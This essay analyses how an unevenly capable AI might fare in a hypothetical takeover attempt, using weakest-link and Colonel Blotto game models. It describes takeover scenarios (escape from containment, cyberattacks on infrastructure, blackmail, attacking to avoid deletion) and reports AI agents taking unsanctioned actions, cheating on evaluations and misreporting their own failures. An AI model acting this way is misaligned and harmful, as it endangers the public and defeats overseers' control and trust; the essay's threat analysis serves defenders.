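# Who chooses the battlefield when an unevenly capable AI fights human defenders?

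## What does it mean to choose the battlefield against an AI with uneven abilities?

The AI systems that companies have built so far are uneven. They do some things far better than most people and others worse, and the pattern often has little to do with what people find difficult. Researchers call this jaggedness. In a hypothetical AI takeover, an AI system would gain lasting control over human institutions against the will of the people who run them. Many writers on the subject suppose that this system would surpass people at everything. If an uneven AI tried to seize power instead, the result might depend on the kind of fight and on which side chose it.

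To choose the battlefield is to settle which domain decides the outcome. A domain is a field in which two sides can fight, such as computer networks, law, finance, persuasion or physical force. An ability differs from a domain because it can have effects in several domains. For example, a good hacker can empty a bank account or stop a power station. The defenders are the people and institutions that try to stop the AI, with whatever tools they have.

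### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that an attacker that is superhuman in a single domain can do all its fighting there, so its weaknesses elsewhere don't matter if victory in that domain is enough for a takeover. The clearest version is in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post by otto.barten and Martin (2025) that pictures defence as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each covering holes in the others. Under its "single domain theorem", the whole stack fails once the attacker can win in one domain sufficient for takeover. The post's example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, talks a human into copying it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again.

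Despite the name, the post contains no proof, and the statement hardly needs one because it follows almost entirely from the meaning of "sufficient". If victory on computer networks gave an AI control of the world whatever anyone did elsewhere, defences elsewhere would be useless by definition. The open question is whether any domain is sufficient in that sense. otto.barten and Martin concede that they do not know how strong a single ability would have to be, though they find it plausible that the synthesis of an extremely deadly bioweapon would qualify. Their own illustration also crosses domains, because the AI needs persuasion to obtain the copy and a physical weapon to make the threat.

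*AI could defeat all of us combined*, a Cold Takes blog essay, supports the same side with a thought experiment. Highly skilled humans on another planet, comparable in number to the world's population and multiplying fast, try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The essay concludes that we should worry about them, and therefore about a large set of AIs without bodies. But the people in this story are good at everything and lack only physical access. An AI with poor physical skills might also give poor instructions to the humans it hired.

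The second claim is that defenders don't have to respond in the same domain where the AI attacks. They can answer a hacker with an arrest, a frozen account or a disconnected cable, so the AI's worst ability matters, perhaps more than its best. No theorem establishes this claim, and the closest arguments to it are about what software cannot do for itself. *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out that hardly any robots could mend power lines or buried cables, drive delivery trucks or replace broken servers. An AI that had beaten everyone online would still need people to keep its hardware running. One reader replied that such robots were coming soon and suggested banning them, partly so that computers would keep needing human maintenance. Such a ban would preserve, in advance, a domain where defenders have the advantage.

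*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* adds obstacles that takeover stories tend to overlook, including the difficulty of building novel weapons and manipulating large groups of people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a plan across several domains without human help. They write that such a system arguably poses a lower risk of autonomous loss of control than one with even abilities, and they call for empirical work on the point. They also offer a counterargument, that an unforeseen jump in the ability to find software vulnerabilities could compromise power grids or banks before defences mature.

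The two camps can agree that the balance between attack and defence varies by domain, but they dispute who gets to exploit the differences. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a single AI system can favour attack in one area and defence in another. In ratings they call speculative, otto.barten and Martin currently give attackers a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and say the balance in physical defence depends on context.

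### An invented profile

Suppose an AI scores 9 in hacking, 6 in persuasion and 2 in physical operations, on a scale without units, and the defenders score 5 in each. These numbers are invented.

| Domain | AI | Defenders | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Physical operations | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Suppose also that one domain decides the conflict and that the side with the higher score there wins. If the AI picks the domain, it picks hacking and leads by 4. If the defenders pick, they pick physical operations and the AI trails by 3. If *a* is the AI's score in a domain and *d* is the defenders' score, the AI's margin is the maximum of *a* − *d* over all domains when the AI chooses, and the minimum when the defenders choose. Who chooses therefore changes the margin by 7 points, which is more than either side's lead in any one domain.

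The choice of battlefield matters only to the extent that the AI's lead over the defenders varies between domains. An AI that scored 6 in everything would lead by 1 everywhere, so the choice would make no difference. The lead also depends on the defenders' scores, so "the AI's worst ability" means the one in which it compares worst with the people it is fighting. If the defenders let their physical operations fall to 1, the AI would lead there too with a score of only 2, and the defenders would have no good domain left to move to.

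The profile is based on the assumption that each of the three domains could decide the conflict, but the two camps disagree about whether this is true. In a real conflict, the outcome might instead depend on the total of several contributions, or on only the weakest or strongest of them.

### Opening, continuing and ending a conflict

A side can choose the battlefield at one stage of a conflict and lose that choice at the next. An attacker who achieves surprise picks the domain in which the conflict opens, as in the "blitz" scenario that otto.barten and Martin describe. The AI in that scenario is superhuman in specific domains, such as hacking and speed, and at least roughly human-level in long-term planning, but it lacks deep strategic foresight. It strikes during its development or shortly afterwards, perhaps after escaping containment. It uses computer networks to attack power, finance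 and communications and to threaten physical systems such as nuclear reactors, in the manner of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It also blackmails people on a large scale and may try to get someone to synthesise known pathogens. It probably aims to cause chaos first, so that it has room to survive, and to consolidate afterwards.

The post gives several reasons an AI might attack while it still had glaring weaknesses. If it expects its developers to delete or replace it, it may prefer a small chance of success to none. It may also pursue a misaligned goal that falls short of world takeover, or misjudge the situation. The post also includes the contrary argument, that a misaligned AI would avoid long-shot bets. Two findings from 2026, neither of which concerns an attempt at takeover, make unsanctioned attacks for lesser goals look less hypothetical.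 The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

How much defenders gain by choosing the battlefield depends a good deal on when the AI attacks. An AI that must strike early will still have its weaknesses, but if it can wait until its physical score has risen from 2 to 6, defenders will gain little by shifting the fight to physical tasks.

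After the first attack, the defenders can also choose where to fight. They can keep fighting on computer networks, or they can send in police, lawyers, bank supervisors or engineers. The law constrains them more than it constrains the AI, which can break into servers, steal money and hire people with it. otto.barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI working for the police could act only after someone had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory, while one working for an army could start a war. But defenders may have lawful access to money, staff and communication channels, as well as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Most of these advantages are more useful outside computer networks, so the defenders have a reason to widen the conflict.

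The first claim, that hacking is enough, is hardest to defend for the end of a conflict. Disrupting networks doesn't by itself give the AI control, and the blitz scenario ends with the AI paying or blackmailing people to build robots and carry out tasks. In the invented profile, the AI is moving from hacking, where it leads by 4, to persuasion, where it leads by 1, to make up for a physical score of 2. This could work, since a bribed technician can repair a cable that no robot can. But the AI then depends on people whom the defenders can also warn, arrest or outbid. Anyone who thinks hacking is enough has to believe that this last step is easy, or that threats alone make it unnecessary.

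To end the fight, the defenders must find and stop every copy of the AI that could resume the attack. That search may take them back onto the networks where they are weakest, even after they have succeeded everywhere else.

### What "superhuman" leaves open

The word "superhuman" is ambiguous when an AI's abilities vary. The invented AI averages about 5.7 against the defenders' 5, so it is superhuman on average, but it is far above them at its best and far below them at its worst. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its best performance and people who judge it by its worst disagree about how capable it is and how fast it is improving. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, and worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic.

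Coey also warns against treating the worst case as the cautious measure. In a very uneven system, the best abilities will be far beyond human level by the time the weakest one reaches it. If all three of the AI's scores in the invented profile rose by 3, it would match the defenders in physical operations but lead by 7 in hacking and by 4 in persuasion, so defenders who waited for physical parity before taking the AI seriously would have waited too long.

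A second ambiguity is which humans the AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues measure a model's lead on a task by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result depends on whether those people are ordinary adults or experts, and for computer security they recommend experts. Their method also compares the model with unaided people, though they note that tools could change the performance of both. In a conflict, the AI faces an organisation with its equipment, which may be much stronger than any of its members.

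They compute a jaggedness index from these leads, which is the standard deviation of a model's leads across all tasks. It is zero for a model that is equally good or bad relative to humans at everything. The index is convenient for tracking change, but defenders cannot use it to decide where to fight. An AI with 2 in hacking and 9 in physical operations would be exactly as jagged as the invented one, but defenders would need the opposite defence against it.

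### Uneven abilities in real systems

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert humans. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, no longer had this weakness. It scored 75% on the puzzles, above the human average, while its mathematics improved only slightly. These figures are meant only to illustrate the method, and two benchmarks cover a small part of a model's abilities.

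An AI's abilities can be uneven even within hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a new version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed a second simulation, centred on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. In April, AISI had reported that an earlier version could not complete the industrial simulation at all, but cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks. Defenders relying on this apparent weakness could have done so for only about a month.

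The success rates are weak evidence of how the model would do against people who resist, because the simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and the model began with access to them. AISI says the evidence doesn't settle how these abilities would carry over to defended systems in the real world. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

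AI may stay weak for longer at tasks where someone is working against it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner contrasts a scientific team, where everybody wants the AI to succeed, with military and security work, where an adversary has every incentive to make it fail. Toner also expects physical tasks to lag behind cognitive ones, including some that look cognitive but depend on years of tinkering in a laboratory or on long relationships with suppliers. Defenders would want to force a conflict into roughly these conditions.

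An uneven AI may also misjudge its own abilities. Toner describes an experiment in which AI models ran online shops. Gemini reported an unresponsive "publish" button and other technical faults, but nearly all of them were its own failures to click in the right place. An AI that misjudges its abilities like this could get to choose the battlefield and still choose badly. Toner doesn't assume any of these gaps are permanent, and thinks AI is probably improving on many of them.

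## When does the weakest contribution decide an outcome, and when the strongest?

How much an AI's physical weakness matters depends on how its abilities combine to produce an outcome. Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys, whoever pays for them. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions, as when neighbours pay into a fund for street lighting. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer argued that contributions can combine in other ways, and that the way they combine affects how much people are willing to contribute.

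### Sum, minimum and maximum

Suppose that *n* people contribute amounts *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and that *X* is the amount of the good that everyone receives. Hirshleifer compared three rules:

- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

His example of the weakest-link rule is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen decides how strong a sea wall to build on their own land. In Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt's retelling (*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, 2013), the whole island floods if the weakest section breaks, so the total and average strength of the walls don't matter. If three islanders build walls 9, 6 and 2 metres high, a sea that rises above 2 metres floods all three. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, collects other examples,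 including a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a line of people passing bricks.

The best-shot rule fits a search in which one success is enough. If several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone can use the best one, the other laboratories' efforts add nothing to the result.

Under the summation rule, a person can free-ride, which means enjoying what others provide while giving little. An islander on Anarchia, where the weakest-link rule applies, cannot free-ride, because anyone who builds a lower wall than their neighbours also lowers their own protection. The temptation to free-ride is strongest under the best-shot rule, since everyone would like somebody else to make the one effort that counts. Hirshleifer therefore expected groups to fall least short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule and furthest short under the best-shot rule. He thought this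 explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

### Cases in between

Few real situations fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. Later economists added the weaker-link rule, under which the lowest contribution has the largest effect but higher ones still help, and the better-shot rule, under which the highest contribution has the largest effect but lower ones still help. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that these rules are common when countries act together, citing dike building and atmospheric monitoring as examples. So even sea walls, Hirshleifer's example of a strict minimum, may not fit that rule exactly.

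The economist Michael Kremer proposed another intermediate rule in 1993, in which qualities multiply. His O-ring production function takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If we leave out capital, output is

*Y* = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *n* is the number of tasks, with one worker on each, and *B* is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Each *q* is a worker's quality, between 0 and 1. Ten workers with a quality of 0.95 produce about 60% of the maximum. If one of them drops to 0.5, output falls to about 32%, and if one drops to 0 there is no output at all. Unlike under the strict minimum, an improvement by any of the other workers still raises output, as long as nobody is at 0.

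### Different winners from the same scores

A hypothetical AI scores 9 in hacking, 6 in persuasion and 2 in physical operations, while the human defenders score 5 in each. The defenders are stronger if each side's weakest score decides the outcome, but the AI is stronger if the strongest score does.

| Rule | AI | Defenders | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 17 | 15 | AI |
| Weakest link | 2 | 5 | Defenders |
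| Best shot | 9 | 5 | AI |
| O-ring (scores divided by 10, then multiplied) | 0.108 | 0.125 | Defenders |

The summation rule would suit a long war of attrition in which a side can make up for losses in one domain with gains in another. The best-shot rule would suit a conflict that one success can settle, such as the capture of a weapon that lets the AI dictate terms. The weakest-link rule would apply if the AI had to succeed at all of its tasks: breaking into systems, getting people to obey it and keeping its own hardware running. People who claim that one superhuman ability is enough for a takeover are therefore arguing that the best-shot rule applies, while those who point out that software cannot mend its own cables are arguing for something closer to the weakest-link rule.

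The AI's lead under the summation rule is fragile because it depends on counting a point of hacking as equal to a point of physical operations. If physical operations counted double, the defenders would lead by 20 to 19. The defenders' lead under the O-ring rule is fragile too, since one more point in physical operations would raise the AI's product from 0.108 to 0.162, well past the defenders' product. One more point in hacking would raise it only to 0.120, so under this rule the AI would gain far more from improving its weakest ability than its strongest.

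A single formula, the generalised mean, covers the range from minimum to maximum:

*M* = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, *M* is the ordinary average, which ranks the two sides in the same order as the sum. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and *M* approaches the minimum when *p* is very negative. As *p* rises, *M* approaches the maximum. Near *p* = 0, it ranks the sides as the O-ring rule does. The defenders' mean is 5 for every value of *p*, because all their scores are 5. The AI's mean is 5.7 when *p* is 1 and falls below 5 when *p* drops below about 0.25. So the AI would lose its lead under a moderate emphasis on low scores, well short of a strict weakest-link rule.

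The rule can also change during a conflict. An AI may need only one successful attack to start a conflict, but to finish it the AI needs electricity, repairs and obedience all at once, which is much closer to the weakest-link rule. The defenders' search for every copy of the AI also follows that rule. In many conflicts the defence has to hold everywhere while the attacker needs only one breach, but how much this helps the attacker depends on how both sides spread their forces.

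### What happened in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested Hirshleifer's prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. They had pairs of players contribute under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory when the players moved one after the other, but only partly when they moved at the same time.

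Larger groups did much worse. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 14 to 16 people in a group and asked each of them to choose a whole number from 1 to 7, without knowing what the others would choose. A player's payoff in dollars was

0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*k*

where *k* was the player's own choice and *m* was the lowest choice in the group. If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

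If everyone in this game chooses the same number, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their choice alone. A player who moves up by one pays 10 cents more without raising the minimum, while moving down by one saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the minimum falls. The game therefore has seven equilibria, and every player prefers the one at 7.

Over ten rounds, choices quickly fell to 1, the worst equilibrium. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), reports that groups soon converged on the efficient outcome after van Huyck's team removed the penalty for choosing above the minimum. But when the penalty returned for five more rounds, choices fell back to the bottom despite the groups' recent success. Other experimenters have repeated the basic result with groups of 6 to 14.

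The players had too little confidence in one another. They weren't free-riding, since nobody gained from a low minimum. Choosing one number higher always costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least that high, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50% sure of the other person. In a group of 16, if the others choose independently and are equally reliable, a player has to be more than 95% sure of each of the other 15. Consistent with this, pairs who played together repeatedly reached the best equilibrium, but players who met a new partner each time did not.

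Devetag and Ortmann report that groups coordinated more successfully when experimenters raised the reward for coordinating, lowered the cost of effort or allowed more rounds. In a related two-player game, letting both players send messages eliminated coordination failure. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that such failure is probably the exception, inside and outside the laboratory. Cartwright and colleagues are less optimistic about groups of more than three. They tested groups of four in which one member, the leader, chose publicly before the others. Some groups did much better with a leader, but most remained inefficient, and Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers.

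These results are more useful for thinking about the defenders than about the AI. The AI may be unable to improve its lowest score, but it doesn't have to persuade separate parties to make an effort. The defenders are many separate organisations, such as banks, power companies and governments, and each may be reluctant to pay for strong protection if it expects another to leave a gap. They could normally talk to one another, which the groups of 1990 could not, but an AI that cut or corrupted their communications would bring them closer to the conditions those groups faced.

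Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, added an opponent by having groups compete for a prize. Each group had one strong player, who valued the prize highly, and two weak players, who valued it less. When only a group's highest effort counted, the strong players put in most of the effort and the weak ones free-rode. When only the lowest effort counted, almost nobody free-rode. When efforts were added together, all players put in more effort than theory predicted. So Hirshleifer's pattern largely holds when groups compete. But groups in this experiment couldn't attack a particular member of the other side, as an opponent in a real conflict might.

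### Partners repair a weakness, opponents look for it

People who work together have an interest in raising the lowest contribution. On Anarchia, a rich islander can pay for a poor neighbour's wall, and both stay dry. Partners can also work around a weakness by giving each task to whoever does it best. If the invented AI worked with the defenders, it would do the hacking and persuasion, and the humans would do the physical work. The team's scores would be 9, 6 and 5. Its lowest score would be 5, compared with 2 for the AI alone, so the AI's physical weakness would not lower the team's results.

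In a conflict, the defenders withdraw that help. The AI has to manage with its own score of 2, or buy and extort physical labour from other people. The defenders will also try to make physical operations matter more, by disconnecting equipment or refusing to repair it. An opponent can thus turn a contest that looked like a sum into something closer to a minimum by putting pressure on the lowest score. An AI's record as a helpful colleague is therefore little guide to how its weaknesses would affect it in a fight, because its colleagues may have been covering for them.

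The effort needed to find a weakness depends on the opponent. The sea gets over the lowest part of a wall without any search, because it presses on every part at once. Kousky and Zeckhauser note that about 80% of New Orleans was under water on 31 August 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, largely because levees around Lake Pontchartrain failed. They leave open whether the levees failed because the design standard covered only a Category 3 hurricane or because the design and construction were faulty. A human opponent with limited forces can rarely attack everywhere at once, so it has to learn where the weak section is and then get there.

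Partners need much the same information to repair the weakness. Cartwright and colleagues point out that anyone can walk round an island and look at the walls. In other groups, only the lowest contribution is visible. Contributors to a special issue of a journal, for example, may see that it is late without knowing how far along everyone else is. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link model in which each participant knows only their own costs, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Defenders who hide their weak points from an attacker may therefore make it harder for their own allies to fix them. An AI that knows its own abilities well enough doesn't face quite the same trade-off, because it can work on a weakness without telling anyone.

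### A known weakness that the opponent cannot use

An opponent may know exactly where a weakness is and still be unable to benefit from it. Brooks gives an example in his criticism of Hirshleifer's island, Anarchia. Suppose the island is a square, with one person living on the western half and another on the eastern half. In the standard account, if the easterner builds no wall, the westerner shouldn't either, because the water would come in from the east. But the westerner could build an inner wall across the middle of the island, which would keep the western half dry even if the eastern coast were open to the sea.

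If *a* is the height of the western sea wall, *b* the height of the eastern one and *c* the height of the inner wall, the westerner is safe up to a sea level of

min(*a*, max(*b*, *c*))

Water can reach the western half directly over *a*, or over both *b* and *c*. On the eastern route, the higher wall stops the water, so those two walls follow the best-shot rule. Water from either route can flood the land, so the routes together follow the weakest-link rule. With *a* = 9, *b* = 2 and no inner wall, the westerner is safe only from floods of up to 2 metres. An inner wall of 6 metres raises that limit to 6.

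If an enemy could raise the sea at will and knew the height of every wall, it could flood the eastern half by raising the water above the 2-metre eastern wall. That weakness would be decisive for the person who lives there, but the westerner would remain safe until the water passed 6 metres. Knowing about the low wall would not help the enemy against the westerner, because that wall no longer decides whether the western half floods. Brooks's island is imaginary, so it proves only that such a case is possible, not that it is common.

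Each person's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the inner wall adds a third side for the westerner. If both then protect themselves separately, they need five sides of wall in total, while a shared wall around the coast would need four. The option of an inner wall also limits how much the westerner will give the neighbour towards a shared one. In Brooks's analysis, the westerner might pay for almost three of the shared wall's four sides, but no more, since three sides would keep the westerner safe without the neighbour's help.

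An AI would have the equivalent of an inner wall if it could get what it wanted without physical work, or if it had reliable people or machines to do that work. Even if the defenders knew that it scored 2 in physical operations, they might have no way to exploit this. The weakest-link rule would then apply to the lowest-scoring ability they could attack, which is persuasion, where the AI scores 6, and the AI would lead by 6 to 5. If the defenders could attack its physical operations, they would lead by 5 to 2.

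## How large is the advantage of a side that needs only one breach?

Under the weakest-link rule, a side is only as safe as its least protected point. The defender decides how to spread its protection, the attacker decides where to strike, and each tries to guess what the other will do. Game theorists have studied this problem for about a century, mostly through a model called the Colonel Blotto game.

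### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide limited budgets, such as troops or money, among several contests without seeing each other's choices. Whoever puts more into a contest wins it, and each side tries to win contests with the highest total value. The mathematician Émile Borel published the first version in 1921.

Any fixed plan can lose. Suppose each side has 6 units to divide among three contests. A side that plays 2, 2, 2 loses two of the three to an opponent who plays 3, 3, 0. But 3, 3, 0 loses two to 1, 4, 1, which loses two to 2, 2, 2. A predictable player loses, as in rock, paper, scissors, so both sides have to choose their plans at random. Working out how is difficult. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two contests in 1950, and nobody improved much on their solution until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson found methods for three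 or more contests of equal value.

The General Lotto game is an easier version in which budgets bind only on average. A side with a budget of 5 can spend 10 on one occasion and nothing on the next. If one side has a budget of *X* and the other has *Y*, the first can expect to win this share of the total value:

- *X* / (2*Y*) if *X* is less than *Y*
- 1 − *Y* / (2*X*) if *X* is at least *Y*

Sides with equal budgets therefore win half each, and a side with twice its opponent's budget wins 75%, however many contests there are. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of these games for engineers, reports that the Lotto result also approximates the Blotto game well when there are 10 or more contests.

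### When one breach is enough

Paarporn and Marden also present a version in which the defender has to win every contest and the attacker only one. If the defender has a budget of *X*, the attacker has *Y* and there are *n* points to protect, the defender holds all of them with probability

- *X* / (2*nY*) if *X* is less than *nY*
- 1 − *nY* / (2*X*) if *X* is at least *nY*

These are the ordinary Lotto formulas with *Y* replaced by *nY*, so in this model, needing only one breach helps the attacker exactly as much as multiplying its budget by the number of points. The table gives the defender's chances against an attacker with a budget of 1.

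| Defender's budget | Chance of holding one point | Chance of holding all five points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% |

Once the defender's budget is above *nY*, the defender has to double it each time to halve the risk of a breach. To hold five points with 99% probability, the defender would need 250 times the attacker's budget.

The defender gives every point the same protection, because the attacker would exploit any weaker one. The level must also be unpredictable, or the attacker could always send slightly more. With a budget of 5, the defender draws one random number between 0 and 2 and puts that amount on all five points, which uses 5 on average. The attacker then gains nothing from striking two points at once, because if its larger attack fails, so does its smaller one. An attack of strength 1 succeeds half the time and an attack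 of strength 2 always succeeds, so an attacker limited to an average strength of 1 can't breach the defences more than half the time.

The attacker picks one of the five points at random and strikes with a random force between 0 and 2. Each unit of protection adds 10 percentage points to the defender's chance of winning, wherever the defender puts it, so a defender with 5 units can't do better than 50%.

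A defender with a budget of only 2 does best to abandon all five points 60% of the time and defend them properly the other 40%. It wins half of the conflicts in which it defends them, which gives the 20% in the table.

The figures depend heavily on the assumption that each side has to stay within its budget only on average. If the attacker could never spend more than 1, a defender with 5 could put 1 on every point and never lose, since ties go to the defender in this model. In the Lotto version, the defender's chance of not losing is only 50%. That version therefore suits an attacker who can save up for an occasional large strike, perhaps by hoarding stolen money or undisclosed software flaws, and it exaggerates the danger from one who can't.

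### Fighting when luck matters

In the Blotto and Lotto games, the larger force always wins a contest, and a side gains nothing by leaving force unused. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) drops both assumptions and studies a defender who has to hold several fronts. Luck affects each front, so a side that supplies three quarters of the combined force at a front wins it with probability three quarters. Unused force also keeps its value, so each side decides how much force the prize is worth.

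Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage at every front. The defender can still win, but on average it spends as much on defense as it gains, so it sometimes surrenders without a fight. With five fronts, the payoff is zero when the defender values success less than four times as much as the attacker does. Human society would presumably value avoiding a takeover far more than that, but a single company deciding how much to spend on its own network might not.

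Luck also changes the attacker's best strategy from concentrating on one front to attacking every front with equal force, because the first unit of force on a front improves the attacker's chance of winning there more than later units do.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both kinds of game on 96 students at Purdue University. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, half as attacker and half as defender. A defender who held all four targets won 200 tokens, and an attacker who took at least one won 40 or 80, depending on the round. Players lost every token they committed. In some sessions the larger force always won a target (the "auction" rule), while in others each side's chance of winning a target equaled its share of the force there (the "lottery" rule). The predicted success rates below assume that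 each side plays its best strategy.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker's predicted success | Attacker's actual success | Attackers who struck at most one target | Defenders who covered all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% |
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% |

Under the auction rule, people behaved much as the theory predicts. Most attackers concentrated, and most defenders covered all four targets. When the attacker's prize was 80, defenders gave up all four targets in 30% of rounds, close to the predicted 37.5%. Attackers won about two thirds of the time at this prize value, although winning was worth much less to them than to the defenders.

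Under the lottery rule, attackers should have struck all four targets, but more than half the time they struck one or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need, in this case one. It isn't clear that this habit reduced the attackers' earnings much. Excluding attacks that cost more than twice the predicted amount, attacks on a single target earned an estimated 3.83 tokens when the prize was 40, compared with 6.66 for attacks on all four. With every attack included, the estimates were 2.84 and 3.13. An AI that calculated its chances better than these students might not have this habit, so defenders shouldn't count on it to strike one place at a time.

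### Attackers that are stronger in some places than others

The attackers in these games can bring their whole strength to bear at any point. An uneven AI can't, because a unit of effort gets it much further in some domains than in others. Paarporn and Marden describe a variation, known as the favoritism rule, that comes closer. One side has a head start of *p* in a contest and wins it if

*x* + *p* ≥ *y*

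where *x* is what that side spends there and *y* is what its opponent spends. The head start can be negative, which makes it a handicap.

In the invented profile, where the AI scores 9, 6 and 2 against the defenders' 5, the defenders would have head starts of −4 in hacking, −1 in persuasion and +3 in physical operations. They would have to spend 4 units on hacking and 1 on persuasion to draw level, even if the AI spent nothing. Their surplus of 3 would save them from spending on physical operations, but they couldn't transfer it to the other two. If a breach in hacking were enough to win, the AI would never need to challenge them in physical operations.

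A fixed advantage is worth less when each side tries to win as much value as it can across all the contests. Paarporn and Marden give formulas for a side that commits part of its budget in advance, where its opponent can see it. When the two sides have equal total budgets, a side that keeps everything flexible wins half of the value. If it commits half its budget in advance, it wins about 46%, and if it commits everything, it wins nothing, because the opponent can slightly exceed each known amount. This suggests that a well-known lead in hacking would be less useful to an AI than the same amount of strength it could use anywhere. But the result doesn't apply to conflicts that a single breach can settle, because the attacker then needs only a large enough lead in one place.

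In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (August 2026) analysed a game in which an unevenly capable attacker needs only one breach. The attacker has a separate budget for each type of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, and can't move resources between them. The defender has several kinds of resource, and each may work well against some attacks and poorly against others. The defender's chance of success depends on α, which is the attacker's budget for each type of attack divided by the average defence against it, summed over all types. The defender succeeds with probability 1 − α/2 when α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) when it is larger.

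Suppose the attacker has 3 units for one type of attack and 1 for another. The defender has 1 unit of a specialist resource that stops only the stronger attack, and 4 units of a second resource. If the second resource works only against the weaker attack, α is 3/1 + 1/4, or 3.25, and the defender succeeds about 15% of the time. If the second resource also works against the stronger attack at 80% effectiveness, the defender should use about 55% of that resource against the stronger attack, which raises the defender's chance of success to about 30%.

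Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved that the formula is exact for two types of attack when the defender has one specialist and one flexible resource. In a numerical test with five types, their upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance differed by less than 0.00000003.

The formula also implies, though the paper does not discuss it, that an attacker who is strong in only one type of attack is easier to stop than one with the same total strength spread evenly. Take five types of attack and a defender with a budget of 5 units that work equally well against all of them. If the attacker has 0.2 units for each type, the defender succeeds 50% of the time. If the attacker instead has 0.8 for one type and 0.05 for each of the others, the total is still 1, but the defender succeeds 68% of the time, because it can put half of its budget against the one serious threat and split the rest among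 the other four.

This depends on two conditions. First, the defender must be able to move its resources. If it has five separate specialist resources of 1 unit each, it succeeds 50% of the time against either attacker. Second, the AI's strength in one domain must come at the expense of its strength elsewhere. If the attacker's largest budget rises from 0.8 to 4 while the others stay at 0.05, even the fully flexible defender succeeds only about 30% of the time. This second condition may well fail, because an AI that becomes much better at hacking doesn't have to become worse at anything else.

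### The single domain theorem

In their "single domain theorem", otto.barten and Martin apply the one-breach rule to whole domains, arguing that an AI that wins in one sufficient domain defeats every layer of defence. The theorem contains no probabilities, but the formulas above show how much the defenders' chances depend on the number of domains sufficient for a takeover. If defenders have 5 units to the AI's 1 and five domains are each sufficient, they hold out 50% of the time. If only one domain is sufficient and they know which, they can put all their units there and hold out 90% of the time. If no single domain is sufficient, the AI has to win in several, and the defenders no longer need to hold everywhere.

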